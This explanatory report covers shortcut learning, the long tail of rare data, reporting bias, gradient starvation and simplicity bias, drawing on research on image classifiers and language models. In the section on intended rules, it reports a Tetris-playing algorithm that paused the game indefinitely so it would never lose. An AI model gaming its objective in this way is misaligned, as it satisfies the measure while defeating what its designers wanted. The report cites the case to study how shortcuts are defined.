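# Shortcut learning and the failure of language models on rare cases

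## Prediction, frequency and three meanings of rare

A language model is a computer system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists four stages in the training of a modern model. In the first, pretraining, the model only predicts the next word, across billions of words of text, mostly from the web. The later stages teach it to follow instructions, match human preferences and reason through problems that have a checkable answer.

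Researchers trace two kinds of failure partly to this way of learning. One is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that usually accompanies the right answer instead of what makes the answer right. The other is weak performance on facts, wordings and situations that seldom appeared in the training text. Both concern rare cases, but "rare" means something different in each, and it has a third meaning in everyday talk about dangerous situations.

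### Predicting the next token

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in English most common words are a single token. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model in Jurafsky and Martin's simplified example assigns probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The training text contains the true continuation, so the training program can score the guess at once. The score is the cross-entropy loss, and at a single position it is

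loss = −log p(true next token).

If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. The loss would be zero if the model gave the right word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If "all" is followed by "the", to which the example model gives a probability of 0.77, the loss at that position is 0.26 and the average over the two positions is 0.54. Jurafsky and Martin describe training as adjusting the numbers inside the network, step by step, so that this average falls.

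An average has weights in it, and they become visible when one sorts the positions by the word that stands there. Write T for the number of tokens in the text and T<sub>v</sub> for the number of times word v occurs. Then

average loss = Σ<sub>v</sub> (T<sub>v</sub> / T) × (mean loss on v).

Each word contributes to the average loss in proportion to how often it occurs. The same is true of anything else that recurs in text, such as a fact, a turn of phrase or a type of situation. If one pattern covers 99 of every 100 positions and another covers the remaining one, reducing the loss on the common pattern by 0.1 nats lowers the average by 0.099 nats, while the same reduction on the uncommon pattern lowers it by 0.001. The loss on the uncommon pattern would have to fall by 9.9 nats to lower the average as much.

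*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) applied the decomposition above to small models trained on the same text with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. The 2,500 most frequent words made up about 75 per cent of the text and nearly 75 per cent of the total loss, so the large loss on each rare word did not make up for how few rare words there were. Moving to the largest vocabulary cut the loss on those frequent words by about 0.1 nats. On the rarest 20,000 words, the loss rose from 11.18 to 13.40 nats, and the typical probability of the right word fell from about one in 72,000 to one in 660,000. The overall average, which training minimises, still improved from 3.179 to 3.136, even though the typical probability of the right rare word had fallen about ninefold. Kim's models had 85 million parameters, or 450 million in a follow-up that gave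 the same pattern. Both are tiny by current standards, but the average loss weights words by frequency at any model size.

A model reaches the lowest possible average loss by getting every probability right, including those of rare items, so minimizing the loss does not require errors on them. Weighting items by frequency starts to matter when data, capacity or training time runs short.

### The long tail

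How much of a text consists of rare items depends on how frequency falls from the most common item to the least common. Word frequencies tend to follow Zipf's law. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) gives the law as frequency proportional to 1/r<sup>s</sup>, where r is the word's rank and s is close to 1. The second most common word therefore occurs about half as often as the most common, and the 100th about 1/100 as often.

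Consider a list of 100,000 items in which the item of rank r occurs in proportion to 1/r. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is 5.19, and the sum up to 1/100,000 is 12.09, so the top hundred items account for 5.19/12.09, or 43 per cent, of all occurrences. The last 90,000 items account for 19 per cent, although the rarest makes up only about one in 1.2 million occurrences. Someone who reads a lot will therefore meet rare items constantly but hardly ever see the same one twice. The many rare items that together make up a large share of the whole are called the long tail.

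The invented list is close to real text. Its top 2,500 items make up just under 70 per cent of occurrences, while Kim measured 74.4 per cent in one collection of web text and 75.5 per cent in another. The law describes most of the vocabulary well, but *Adam's Law* (2026) notes that real frequencies depart from it among the very rarest tokens, where a good fit would be most useful for this report.

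Sentences are a harder case than words, because nearly every sentence is rare and people keep producing new ones. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested how well models estimate the probability of such sentences. The true probabilities of English sentences are unknown, so they trained one model on 1.5 million sentences from the web, treated its output as an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute exactly, and trained further models on samples of that output. In the artificial language, the ordinary question "so what's going to happen?" has a log-probability of −17.4, or about one in 36 million if the logarithm is natural. The new models underestimated the probability of unseen sentences, and the error grew as the sentences became rarer. Training on 30 million sentences instead of one million reduced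 this underestimation but did not eliminate it. The models also overestimated the probability of garbled word strings. The usual measure, an average over held-out text, would not have revealed this pattern because it does not show how the errors are distributed between common and rare sentences.

The boundary of the tail is vaguer for knowledge than for words or sentences. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition in the literature they surveyed. They use the term to cover small languages and dialects, the culture and history of regions with little presence online, specialist subjects, and events too recent or too old for the web to cover well. They also state that the expected size of the adjustment a fact causes in the model during training is proportional to the fact's frequency in the training text.

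### Two kinds of test

The common way of testing a model gives each kind of case the same weight in the score as it has in the training data. Developers shuffle a collection of examples, set part of it aside for testing and train on the rest, so both parts come from the same source in the same proportions. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) writes this condition as P<sub>train</sub>(X, Y) = P<sub>test</sub>(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the right answer. A test that meets it is a same-distribution test (researchers write "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). When the two distributions differ, the test is a shifted test ("out-of-distribution", or "o.o.d.").

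*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a well-known example of image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a same-distribution test holds 1,000 photographs of cows, 990 of them taken on grass. A program that only detects grass scores 99 per cent. On a shifted test made up only of beach photographs, it scores zero. As Geirhos and colleagues observe, a rule only has to be roughly right where most of the probability lies to get a high average on a same-distribution test. Language models also do worse on shifted tests. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* cites a drop in accuracy of more than 20 per cent for BERT, an early and much-studied language model.

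A shifted test covers only the shift its makers thought of. A program that recognises cows on beaches may still fail to recognise them in snow or in a lorry.

The grass detector fails on the beach because a feature can predict an outcome without causing it. On a winter evening, gritting lorries on the road are a good sign that there will be ice in the morning, but they don't cause the ice. The council sends them out when frost is forecast, the frost makes the ice, and the salt they spread keeps some of it from forming. Predicting ice from lorries works well as long as the council sends them out only ahead of frost. It would fail if the lorries were out for a driver training exercise in June, and keeping them in the depot to prevent ice would lead to more ice. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the next word, so it is the same whether the model used the frost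 or the lorries to predict "ice".

Geirhos and colleagues report a similar medical case. A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that and how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The token therefore helped predict pneumonia even though it played no part in causing it.

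### What "rare" can mean

A thing may be rare in text because people seldom write about it, even if it is common in the world. Gordon and Van Durme (*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, 2013) searched counts drawn from about a trillion words of web text for body parts after "his", "her", "my" or "your". Eyes came up 18.5 million times and spleens 47,000 times, a ratio of about 390 to one, although almost everybody has both. In the same counts, "murdered" occurs nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch between the world and its description reporting bias. They attribute it to speakers leaving out what the listener can take for granted and dwelling on what is interesting.

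The cow on the beach is rare in another way. Cows and beaches are both common in photographs and in print, but they form an uncommon combination in which the usual cue, here the presence or absence of grass, points to the wrong answer. Scarcity alone does not produce the difficulty. Cows standing next to a piano in a meadow are probably scarcer than cows on beaches, but a grass detector still gets them right because the grass is there.

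Doctors, pilots and insurers use "rare" in another sense, for an event that seldom happens but has serious consequences if missed. Plane crashes are rare in this sense but common in text. Gordon and Van Durme compared American crash figures for 2006 with the number of times phrases such as "plane crash" and "car accident" occur in their web counts. The last column below gives the ratio of the two.

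| Vehicle | US crashes, 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The last column is only a rough index, because the web text covers crashes from any year and country, and presumably some from films and novels, while the crash figures cover one country in one year. But the gap between planes and cars, about 18,000 to one, is far too wide for these mismatches to explain easily.

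News coverage of death is similarly lopsided. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 per cent of deaths from those causes but 7 per cent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, though terrorism killed 16 people in the country that year. A rare cause of death can therefore get far more coverage than a common one. However, models also train on other kinds of text, such as medical textbooks, which cover heart disease at length, and Gordon and Van Durme expect reporting bias to vary with the genre.

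A model that learns from text inherits some of this bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that text makes it hard to tell likely events from unlikely ones because writers dwell on the unusual, whereas impossible events hardly appear in text and models correctly give them low probability. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked large models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. Text is misleading about colour because people mention a blue pencil more readily than a yellow one. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerate the bias, but Liu and colleagues concluded that very large ones can overcome at least the kinds that come from words appearing near each other. Typical colour is a simple property, and their result does not settle how models handle events or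 risks.

Some cases are rare in all three senses. For example, doctors may hardly ever see a particular dangerous infection, few web pages may describe it, and its first symptoms may nearly always be those of a cold. Other cases are rare in only some of these senses, and evidence about one kind of rarity does not carry over to another. An experiment on facts that only a handful of documents mention is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a passenger who reports smoke in the cabin, since people have written a great deal about burning aircraft. The model could still misjudge the passenger's report if most smells of smoke on board in its training text turned out to come from cigarettes.

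## What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails when the distribution shifts. A decision rule is the relation between input and answer that a trained network computes. Nobody writes this rule down, so researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour. They compare it with the designers' intended rule, which still works after the shift.

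### Stars and moons

To show the difference, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Each of the 4,000 training images had one white shape on it. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify every training image correctly. On 2,000 test images with the shapes placed anywhere, its accuracy was 51.0 per cent, about the level of chance, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position rather than their appearance.

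At least three rules separate the stars from the moons in the training images. A model can go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules would score perfectly on test images from the same distribution, and nothing in the images shows which one the designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues group decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before it.

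| Set | A rule that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|
| All possible rules | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel (both shapes are white) |
| Rules that fit the training images | Memorise the 4,000 images and guess on all others |
| Rules that also pass a same-distribution test | Go by location, or count white pixels |
| The intended rule | Go by shape |

They also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image. This one then averaged the filters' outputs, which discards most of the information about location. It scored 100 per cent on both the training images and the test with random positions, so its design had blocked the location shortcut. This does not prove that it learned shape, because the moons in the test were still smaller than the stars, and a network that counted white pixels would also have scored 100 per cent. Only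 a test that also varied the size of the shapes could distinguish between these two rules.

### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. One is a shortcut opportunity in the data, such as the grass under most photographed cows. The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside photograph, its closest label was "mammal".

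Besides a few illustrative photographs, the same paper reports measurements from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from ten camera sites. It misclassified 19 per cent of images taken at those sites on other days and 41 per cent of images from nine new sites in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal reduced these errors to 8 and 20 per cent. The error still more than doubled at the new sites with most of the scenery gone, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also differ between sites. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier fails more often at new sites, but it does not identify which cue is responsible.

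Geirhos and colleagues argue that large datasets also contain systematic biases, so collecting more data does not remove opportunities for shortcut learning. If photographers like to show cows in meadows, most of their next million cow pictures will have meadows in them too.

The other source is the way a network combines features. When researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, standard image classifiers labelled it an elephant. Skin texture is an attribute of the animal, unlike the grass in a picture of a cow, but the classifiers were wrong to identify the animal from that attribute alone. Training rewards a classifier for telling the categories apart, and any feature that separates them is enough.

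A single pixel can serve as a shortcut. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The pixel had the same position and colour in all images of a category. A common convolutional network trained on the altered images classified 15.56 per cent of normal test images correctly, compared with 94.01 per cent after training on the originals. The rest of each picture was intact, so the network could have learned to recognise the objects as usual. Even a network first trained on the originals lost its accuracy after further training on the altered images. However, the pixel matched the category in every training image, and few natural cues are that reliable.

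Which of the available features a network picks up depends on its inductive bias, the set of assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues divide it into four components:

- **Architecture.** Convolution makes location hard to use, as the stars and moons showed. The protection is specific to the cue. Vision transformers, which have a different design, also fell for the single pixel, dropping from 87 or 89 per cent to about 18.
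- **Training data.** Developers can alter the examples to block a particular shortcut, for instance by varying the textures of objects.
- **Loss.** Cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, for reasons that the next section calculates.
- **Optimisation.** The usual training procedure, gradient descent, tends towards simple functions. Large adjustments at each step favour patterns that many examples share, and small ones make complex patterns and memorisation easier.

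Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution. This risks being circular if the only evidence that a solution is easy is that a network learned it. The location rule for stars and moons is not especially simple by everyday standards. The left half of the canvas holds as many stars as moons, and so does the top half, so the network has to combine horizontal and vertical position. That is easy for a network with a separate connection for every pixel and nothing built in to link a star in one corner with the same star in another. Wu and colleagues measure ease more independently, by how far training moves the numbers inside the network from their starting values. The network trained on altered images reached 90 per cent training accuracy after a much smaller change than the one trained on the originals. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers poorly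 understand how architecture and training method interact.

### The classifier that recognised hospitals

The pneumonia classifier is a well-measured example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the scans were labelled "pneumonia", against 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. The gap arose partly because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and partly because the label was applied more loosely there.

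They scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. A network trained on scans from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached 0.931 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. A program that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH scans. This worked because 91 per cent of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80 per cent of the scans without it came from NIH, so ranking Mount Sinai first puts most pairs in the right order.

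These figures show that knowing the hospital would help, but not whether the network used it. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new scans from the same two | AUC in Indiana |
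|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the same-distribution test, but they did no better in Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy at a new site, because the experimenters changed the cue's usefulness while holding the overall rate of disease constant. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia, and the margins of error overlap for the networks trained on the balanced and the most lopsided data.

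Geirhos and colleagues write that the classifier made its predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all", which overstates the result. The jointly trained network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on NIH scans when each set was tested separately, so that knowing the hospital didn't help. Networks trained at only one of the hospitals scored 0.802 and 0.750 on their own scans. The joint network had apparently learned to read X-rays about as well as they had, and also used the hospital to make its predictions. The Mount Sinai score may still partly reflect a shortcut within that hospital, because patients on the wards had pneumonia more often than those in the emergency department, and a network could tell the two departments' portable scans apart without error.

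Retellings also overstate the role of the metal token that technicians place on the patient. Zech and colleagues noticed the token when they examined a separate network, trained to identify the hospital, which was right for more than 99.9 per cent of scans from Mount Sinai and NIH. The token was not necessary for this, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Removing the tokens from the images would probably have changed little.

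### Designing a test and reading the result

A test drawn from the same distribution as the training data cannot expose a shortcut, so Geirhos and colleagues want tests on shifted data to become standard practice. They set three conditions for a good one. The training and test distributions must clearly differ. The test must have a well-defined right answer, which rules out, for example, asking a photograph classifier to categorise white noise. And most current models must struggle with it, since researchers have limited time and learn little from easy tests.

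The last condition helps researchers find weaknesses, but it biases estimates of how common those weaknesses are. If researchers keep only the tests that models fail, the collection will make models look more fragile than they are. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scanner program needs to know how well it works on all of the hospital's own patients, including those that other programs handle well.

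Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology for interpreting a model's results. In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Rats in one experiment, for example, seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, though rats see colour poorly, but they were smelling the paint. (The story comes from a colleague's recollection, not a published study.) The machine learning version of the rule is that researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains its performance.

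In practice, this means looking for a crude method that does surprisingly well, such as the program that ranked patients by hospital or a system that answers questions about a film without access to it. The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model has an ability, but it does not show that the ability is missing. Geirhos and colleagues accept that deep networks can acquire high-level abilities. Under the rule, researchers would not credit Geirhos and colleagues' own convolutional network with recognising shapes until someone had tested it on large moons and small stars.

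### Intended by whom?

Geirhos and colleagues grant that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". If the person who ordered the star-and-moon network had wanted it to detect position, the same network would have learned the intended rule, and one that went by shape would have been taking the shortcut. Anyone can confirm that the network relies on location by moving the shapes, but saying that moving them should make no difference is a judgement about what the network is for.

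Researchers use different criteria to decide what counts as a shortcut. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined how 287 papers used "spurious", the usual word for a correlation that a model should not rely on. In 44 per cent of the papers, the reason was that the correlation would not hold on new data, in 36 per cent that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28 per cent that it was harmful, and in 18 per cent that a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason.

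These grounds can conflict. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past decisions to prefer men, and inferred an applicant's sex from the names of women's colleges. That cue would have kept predicting the recruiters' decisions if they had gone on deciding as before, but it would still have been harmful. In medicine, however, a cue that no human uses may be welcome, because the aim may be to do better than doctors. The hospital cue is defensible in a program that will only run at Mount Sinai and NIH, where the difference in rates is informative as long as it lasts, but it becomes a shortcut if a hospital in Indiana uses the program.

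In another of their examples, an algorithm trained to play Tetris paused the game so that it would never lose. Its designers did not want this behavior, which occurred under the same conditions as training. The example therefore counts as a shortcut under a definition based on a mismatch with what people wanted, but not under one based on shifted tests.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the most developed argument that the mismatch lies in human expectations. An adversarial example is an input with a change so small that people cannot see it, which nevertheless makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Many researchers had regarded such errors as flukes of training. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers make them because they use patterns that are genuinely informative but easy to disturb. For a task with two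 categories, let y be the right answer, written as +1 or −1, and f(x) the strength of a feature in image x, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over the distribution. It is useful but fragile if, in addition, the worst permitted change δ reverses the relationship:

E[min<sub>δ</sub> y · f(x + δ)] < 0.

If a feature favors the correct label by 0.2 on average, but an invisible change to any image can shift it by 0.5 toward the wrong label, its worst-case average is −0.3. Ordinary training uses only the average on unchanged images, so it does not favor a robust feature over a fragile one that predicts equally well.

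To show that fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until an existing classifier called it a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did the same with the rest of CIFAR-10, choosing the new categories at random. A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3 per cent of normal, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 10 per cent for chance and 95.3 per cent for normal training. In a harder version, all the photographs in a category got the same new label, such as "cat" for every dog, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on this set still reached 43.7 per cent.

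The invisible patterns helped a different network recognise untouched photographs, which suggests they were not accidents of one classifier. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", since people decide which changes to an image should leave its category alone. Therefore, no amount of extra data from the same distribution will teach a network to avoid fragile features. Developers have to build in that preference, for example by training the network on images that each have the worst permitted change applied. An explanation of a classifier in terms people recognise, such as ears and tails, may also leave out much of what the classifier uses.

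Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a feature useful for classifying labelled images may be useful for nothing else. They trained networks on images containing only sturdy or only fragile features, using one method that needs labels and three that don't, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the sturdy features kept at least 79 per cent of the performance of full images under every method, while the fragile ones fell to 31 per cent under the worst method. Li and colleagues call the fragile features shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

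Their criterion is attractive because it doesn't refer to what people want, but it probably wouldn't count grass as a shortcut. Grass is common in cow photographs and covers a large, visible area, so it is useful to a network that fills in hidden parts of those photographs.

Fragile features do not explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit such features from those that exploit a weakness specific to one trained network, which it calls adversarial bugs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides fragile features into artefacts of the dataset and small patterns closely connected to meaningful ones, so some fragile features may be less strange than they look.

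To call a rule a shortcut is to claim that it fails under a given change, which can be measured, and to judge that the change should not matter. The judgement is often easy once someone has said what the system is for. For example, a pneumonia detector intended for hospitals in general has to work in hospitals in Indiana.

### From images to text

Geirhos and colleagues published their account in 2020, before today's language models, and say that their examples lean towards vision. Their evidence from text concerns early models such as BERT, which picked the right line of argument more often than chance by detecting the word "not".

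Two parts of the account are harder to apply to a modern language model. An image classifier trains on a collection that researchers can inspect and divide, so they know which test images come from the same distribution. A language model's pretraining text is on the scale of the web, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a test question is new to the model or a close copy of something in its training data. The intended rule is also less clear. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word as people wrote it. If most pages that mention a popular myth repeat it, a model that continues the myth has predicted the text well, even though a user who wanted to know whether the myth is true would call the same answer a failure.

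## Why training favours the common cue

The higher the probability a model already gives to the right answer on an example, the less that example changes the model in training. Once the model relies on a cue that gives the right answer on most examples, those examples do little to teach it anything else.

### A worked example

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features that take the same values. The intended feature c always equals y. The cue a equals y in a share p of the examples and −y in the rest, which are the minority group. The model computes a score

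s = w<sub>c</sub>c + w<sub>a</sub>a

and gives the right label the probability q = 1/(1 + e<sup>−ys</sup>). The cross-entropy loss, −log q, is then log(1 + e<sup>−ys</sup>), known as the logistic loss.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how fast the average loss would fall if the weight rose. Call this the pull on the weight. Each example contributes 1 − q to the pull, with a minus sign if the feature points to the wrong label. Therefore

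pull on w<sub>c</sub> = p(1 − q<sub>maj</sub>) + (1 − p)(1 − q<sub>min</sub>)

pull on w<sub>a</sub> = p(1 − q<sub>maj</sub>) − (1 − p)(1 − q<sub>min</sub>),

where q<sub>maj</sub> and q<sub>min</sub> are the probabilities of the right label in the majority and the minority.

Before training, both weights are zero and every q is 0.5, so the pull on the intended feature is 0.5 for any p. Now suppose that training has fitted the cue and left w<sub>c</sub> at zero. The pull on w<sub>a</sub> is then zero, which happens when q<sub>maj</sub> = p and q<sub>min</sub> = 1 − p. Putting these values into the first formula gives

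pull on w<sub>c</sub> = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

| Share p | Pull on the intended feature once the cue is fitted | Average loss left, from 0.693 at the start | Further training time until the minority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.325 | 15 |
| 0.98 | 0.039 | 0.098 | 122 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 3,953 |

The last column comes from subtracting the second pull from the first. The majority terms cancel, so w<sub>c</sub> − w<sub>a</sub>, which has to be positive for the model to get the minority right, grows at a rate of 2(1 − p)(1 − q<sub>min</sub>). Only minority examples contribute to it. Solving for the moment when it reaches zero gives a time of

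[ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1 − (1 − p)/p] / [2(1 − p)],

where one unit is the time a constant pull of 1 takes to raise a weight by 1.

In this toy case, the model still learns the intended feature eventually. Both terms in the pull on w<sub>c</sub> are always positive, so the weight never stops growing. The cue affects how long this takes and what the model has learned when training stops.

The calculation assumes that training fits the cue first but doesn't explain why. If both weights start from zero, the pull on the cue is p − 0.5. At p = 0.98 this is 0.48, slightly less than the pull on the intended feature, and the model never gets the minority wrong. The cue needs a head start, which it can get by being easier to learn. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) builds this into a similar model by making the cue five times as large as the intended feature. In the worked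 example with p = 0.9, that would make the cue's contribution to the score initially grow 20 times as fast as the intended feature's.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

In a test set of 10,000 examples with p = 0.98, a model that uses only the cue is right on the 9,800 majority examples and wrong on the 200 minority ones, so its average accuracy is 98 per cent. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time in both groups would have a lower average accuracy, even though it would get 190 of the 200 minority examples right.

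To reveal the failure, researchers divide the examples into groups by label and cue, which gives four groups here, and report the lowest accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(model is right | example is in g).

The cue-only model has a worst-group accuracy of zero, and the other model has 95 per cent. At p = 0.999 the cue-only model's average accuracy rises to 99.9 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy stays at zero. To measure worst-group accuracy properly, someone has to have thought of the right groups.

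A standard example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train classifiers for hair colour. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) report in *Gradient Starvation* that ordinary training reached 94.6 per cent accuracy on average but 40.4 per cent in the worst group, blond men, who make up 0.85 per cent of the training images. If they made up the same share of the test images, classifying them all correctly would raise the average by only half a percentage point. The gap is smaller in the text collections that Bayat and colleagues list. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary training scored 82.4 per cent on average and 67.9 per cent in the worst group. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, it scored 83.1 and 69.5 per cent.

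Using the cue can also improve performance on a test drawn from the same distribution as the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a class of regression models, a trade-off between reliance on the cue and test loss. The worked example doesn't show this because its intended feature predicts the label perfectly, so the cue adds no information. When the intended feature is noisy, as the signs of pneumonia on an X-ray are, the cue does add information, and a developer who picks the model with the best average score may pick the one that relies on the cue most.

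### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term gradient starvation for the way frequent features hold back the learning of less frequent ones. In their analysis, one feature appears in every example of a category and a second appears in a share λ of them. Neither appears in the other category, so each is conclusive on its own. Suppose training stops once the network gives every example in the category a probability of at least 1 − δ. Its probability for an example that has only the second feature is then at most

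1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))<sup>λ</sup>).

With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the network's confidence is 99.99 per cent on examples with the common feature and at most 72 per cent on an example with only the rare one. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that a straight boundary can separate the categories.

They also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs in which they had brightened every dog and darkened every cat. The network classified all the altered test images correctly but only 43.2 per cent of the originals, even though the altered pictures still contained whiskers, ears and muzzles.

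Pezeshki and colleagues later gave a more general definition, based on a feature's strength instead of its frequency. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. They proved that this happens in a simplified network, trained with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights, when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled.

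In their simplest demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network to separate two curved bands of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the bands, the network learned a curved boundary that followed both. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line just fitted through the gap, the network used only the horizontal position. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding the usual safeguards against overfitting did not restore the curve. This case is harsher than the worked example because the straight line makes no mistakes in training, which leaves no minority of examples to correct it. It corresponds to p = 1, where the formula 2p(1 − p) gives zero.

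A second experiment gives ambiguous evidence of a bias towards easy features. Pezeshki and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to separate 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training images and in 10 per cent of the test images. The network scored 91.1 per cent in training and 23.7 per cent on the test, while one trained on grey digits scored about 73 per cent on both. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could agree with the label at most 75 per cent of the time. Colour was therefore the better predictor in training, and even a learner with no bias towards easy features would have relied on it heavily.

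Starvation can also be useful. If the weaker features are accidents of the training set, a network that fails to learn them will do better on new data from the same source. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why large networks overfit less than expected for their size.

### Simplicity bias

As noted in the previous section, calling a solution easy because a network learned it is circular. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, avoid this by counting the straight cuts needed to separate the labels using one feature alone. Their simplest feature needs one cut. On a complex feature, the labels alternate in five or seven bands, so separating them takes four or six cuts.

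Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They then shuffled a feature's values between examples, so that it no longer predicted the label, and checked whether the networks' predictions changed. Shuffling all the complex features at once changed nothing, while shuffling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance, even with 249 complex features. When trained without the simple feature, the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

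The same happened with pictures that had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

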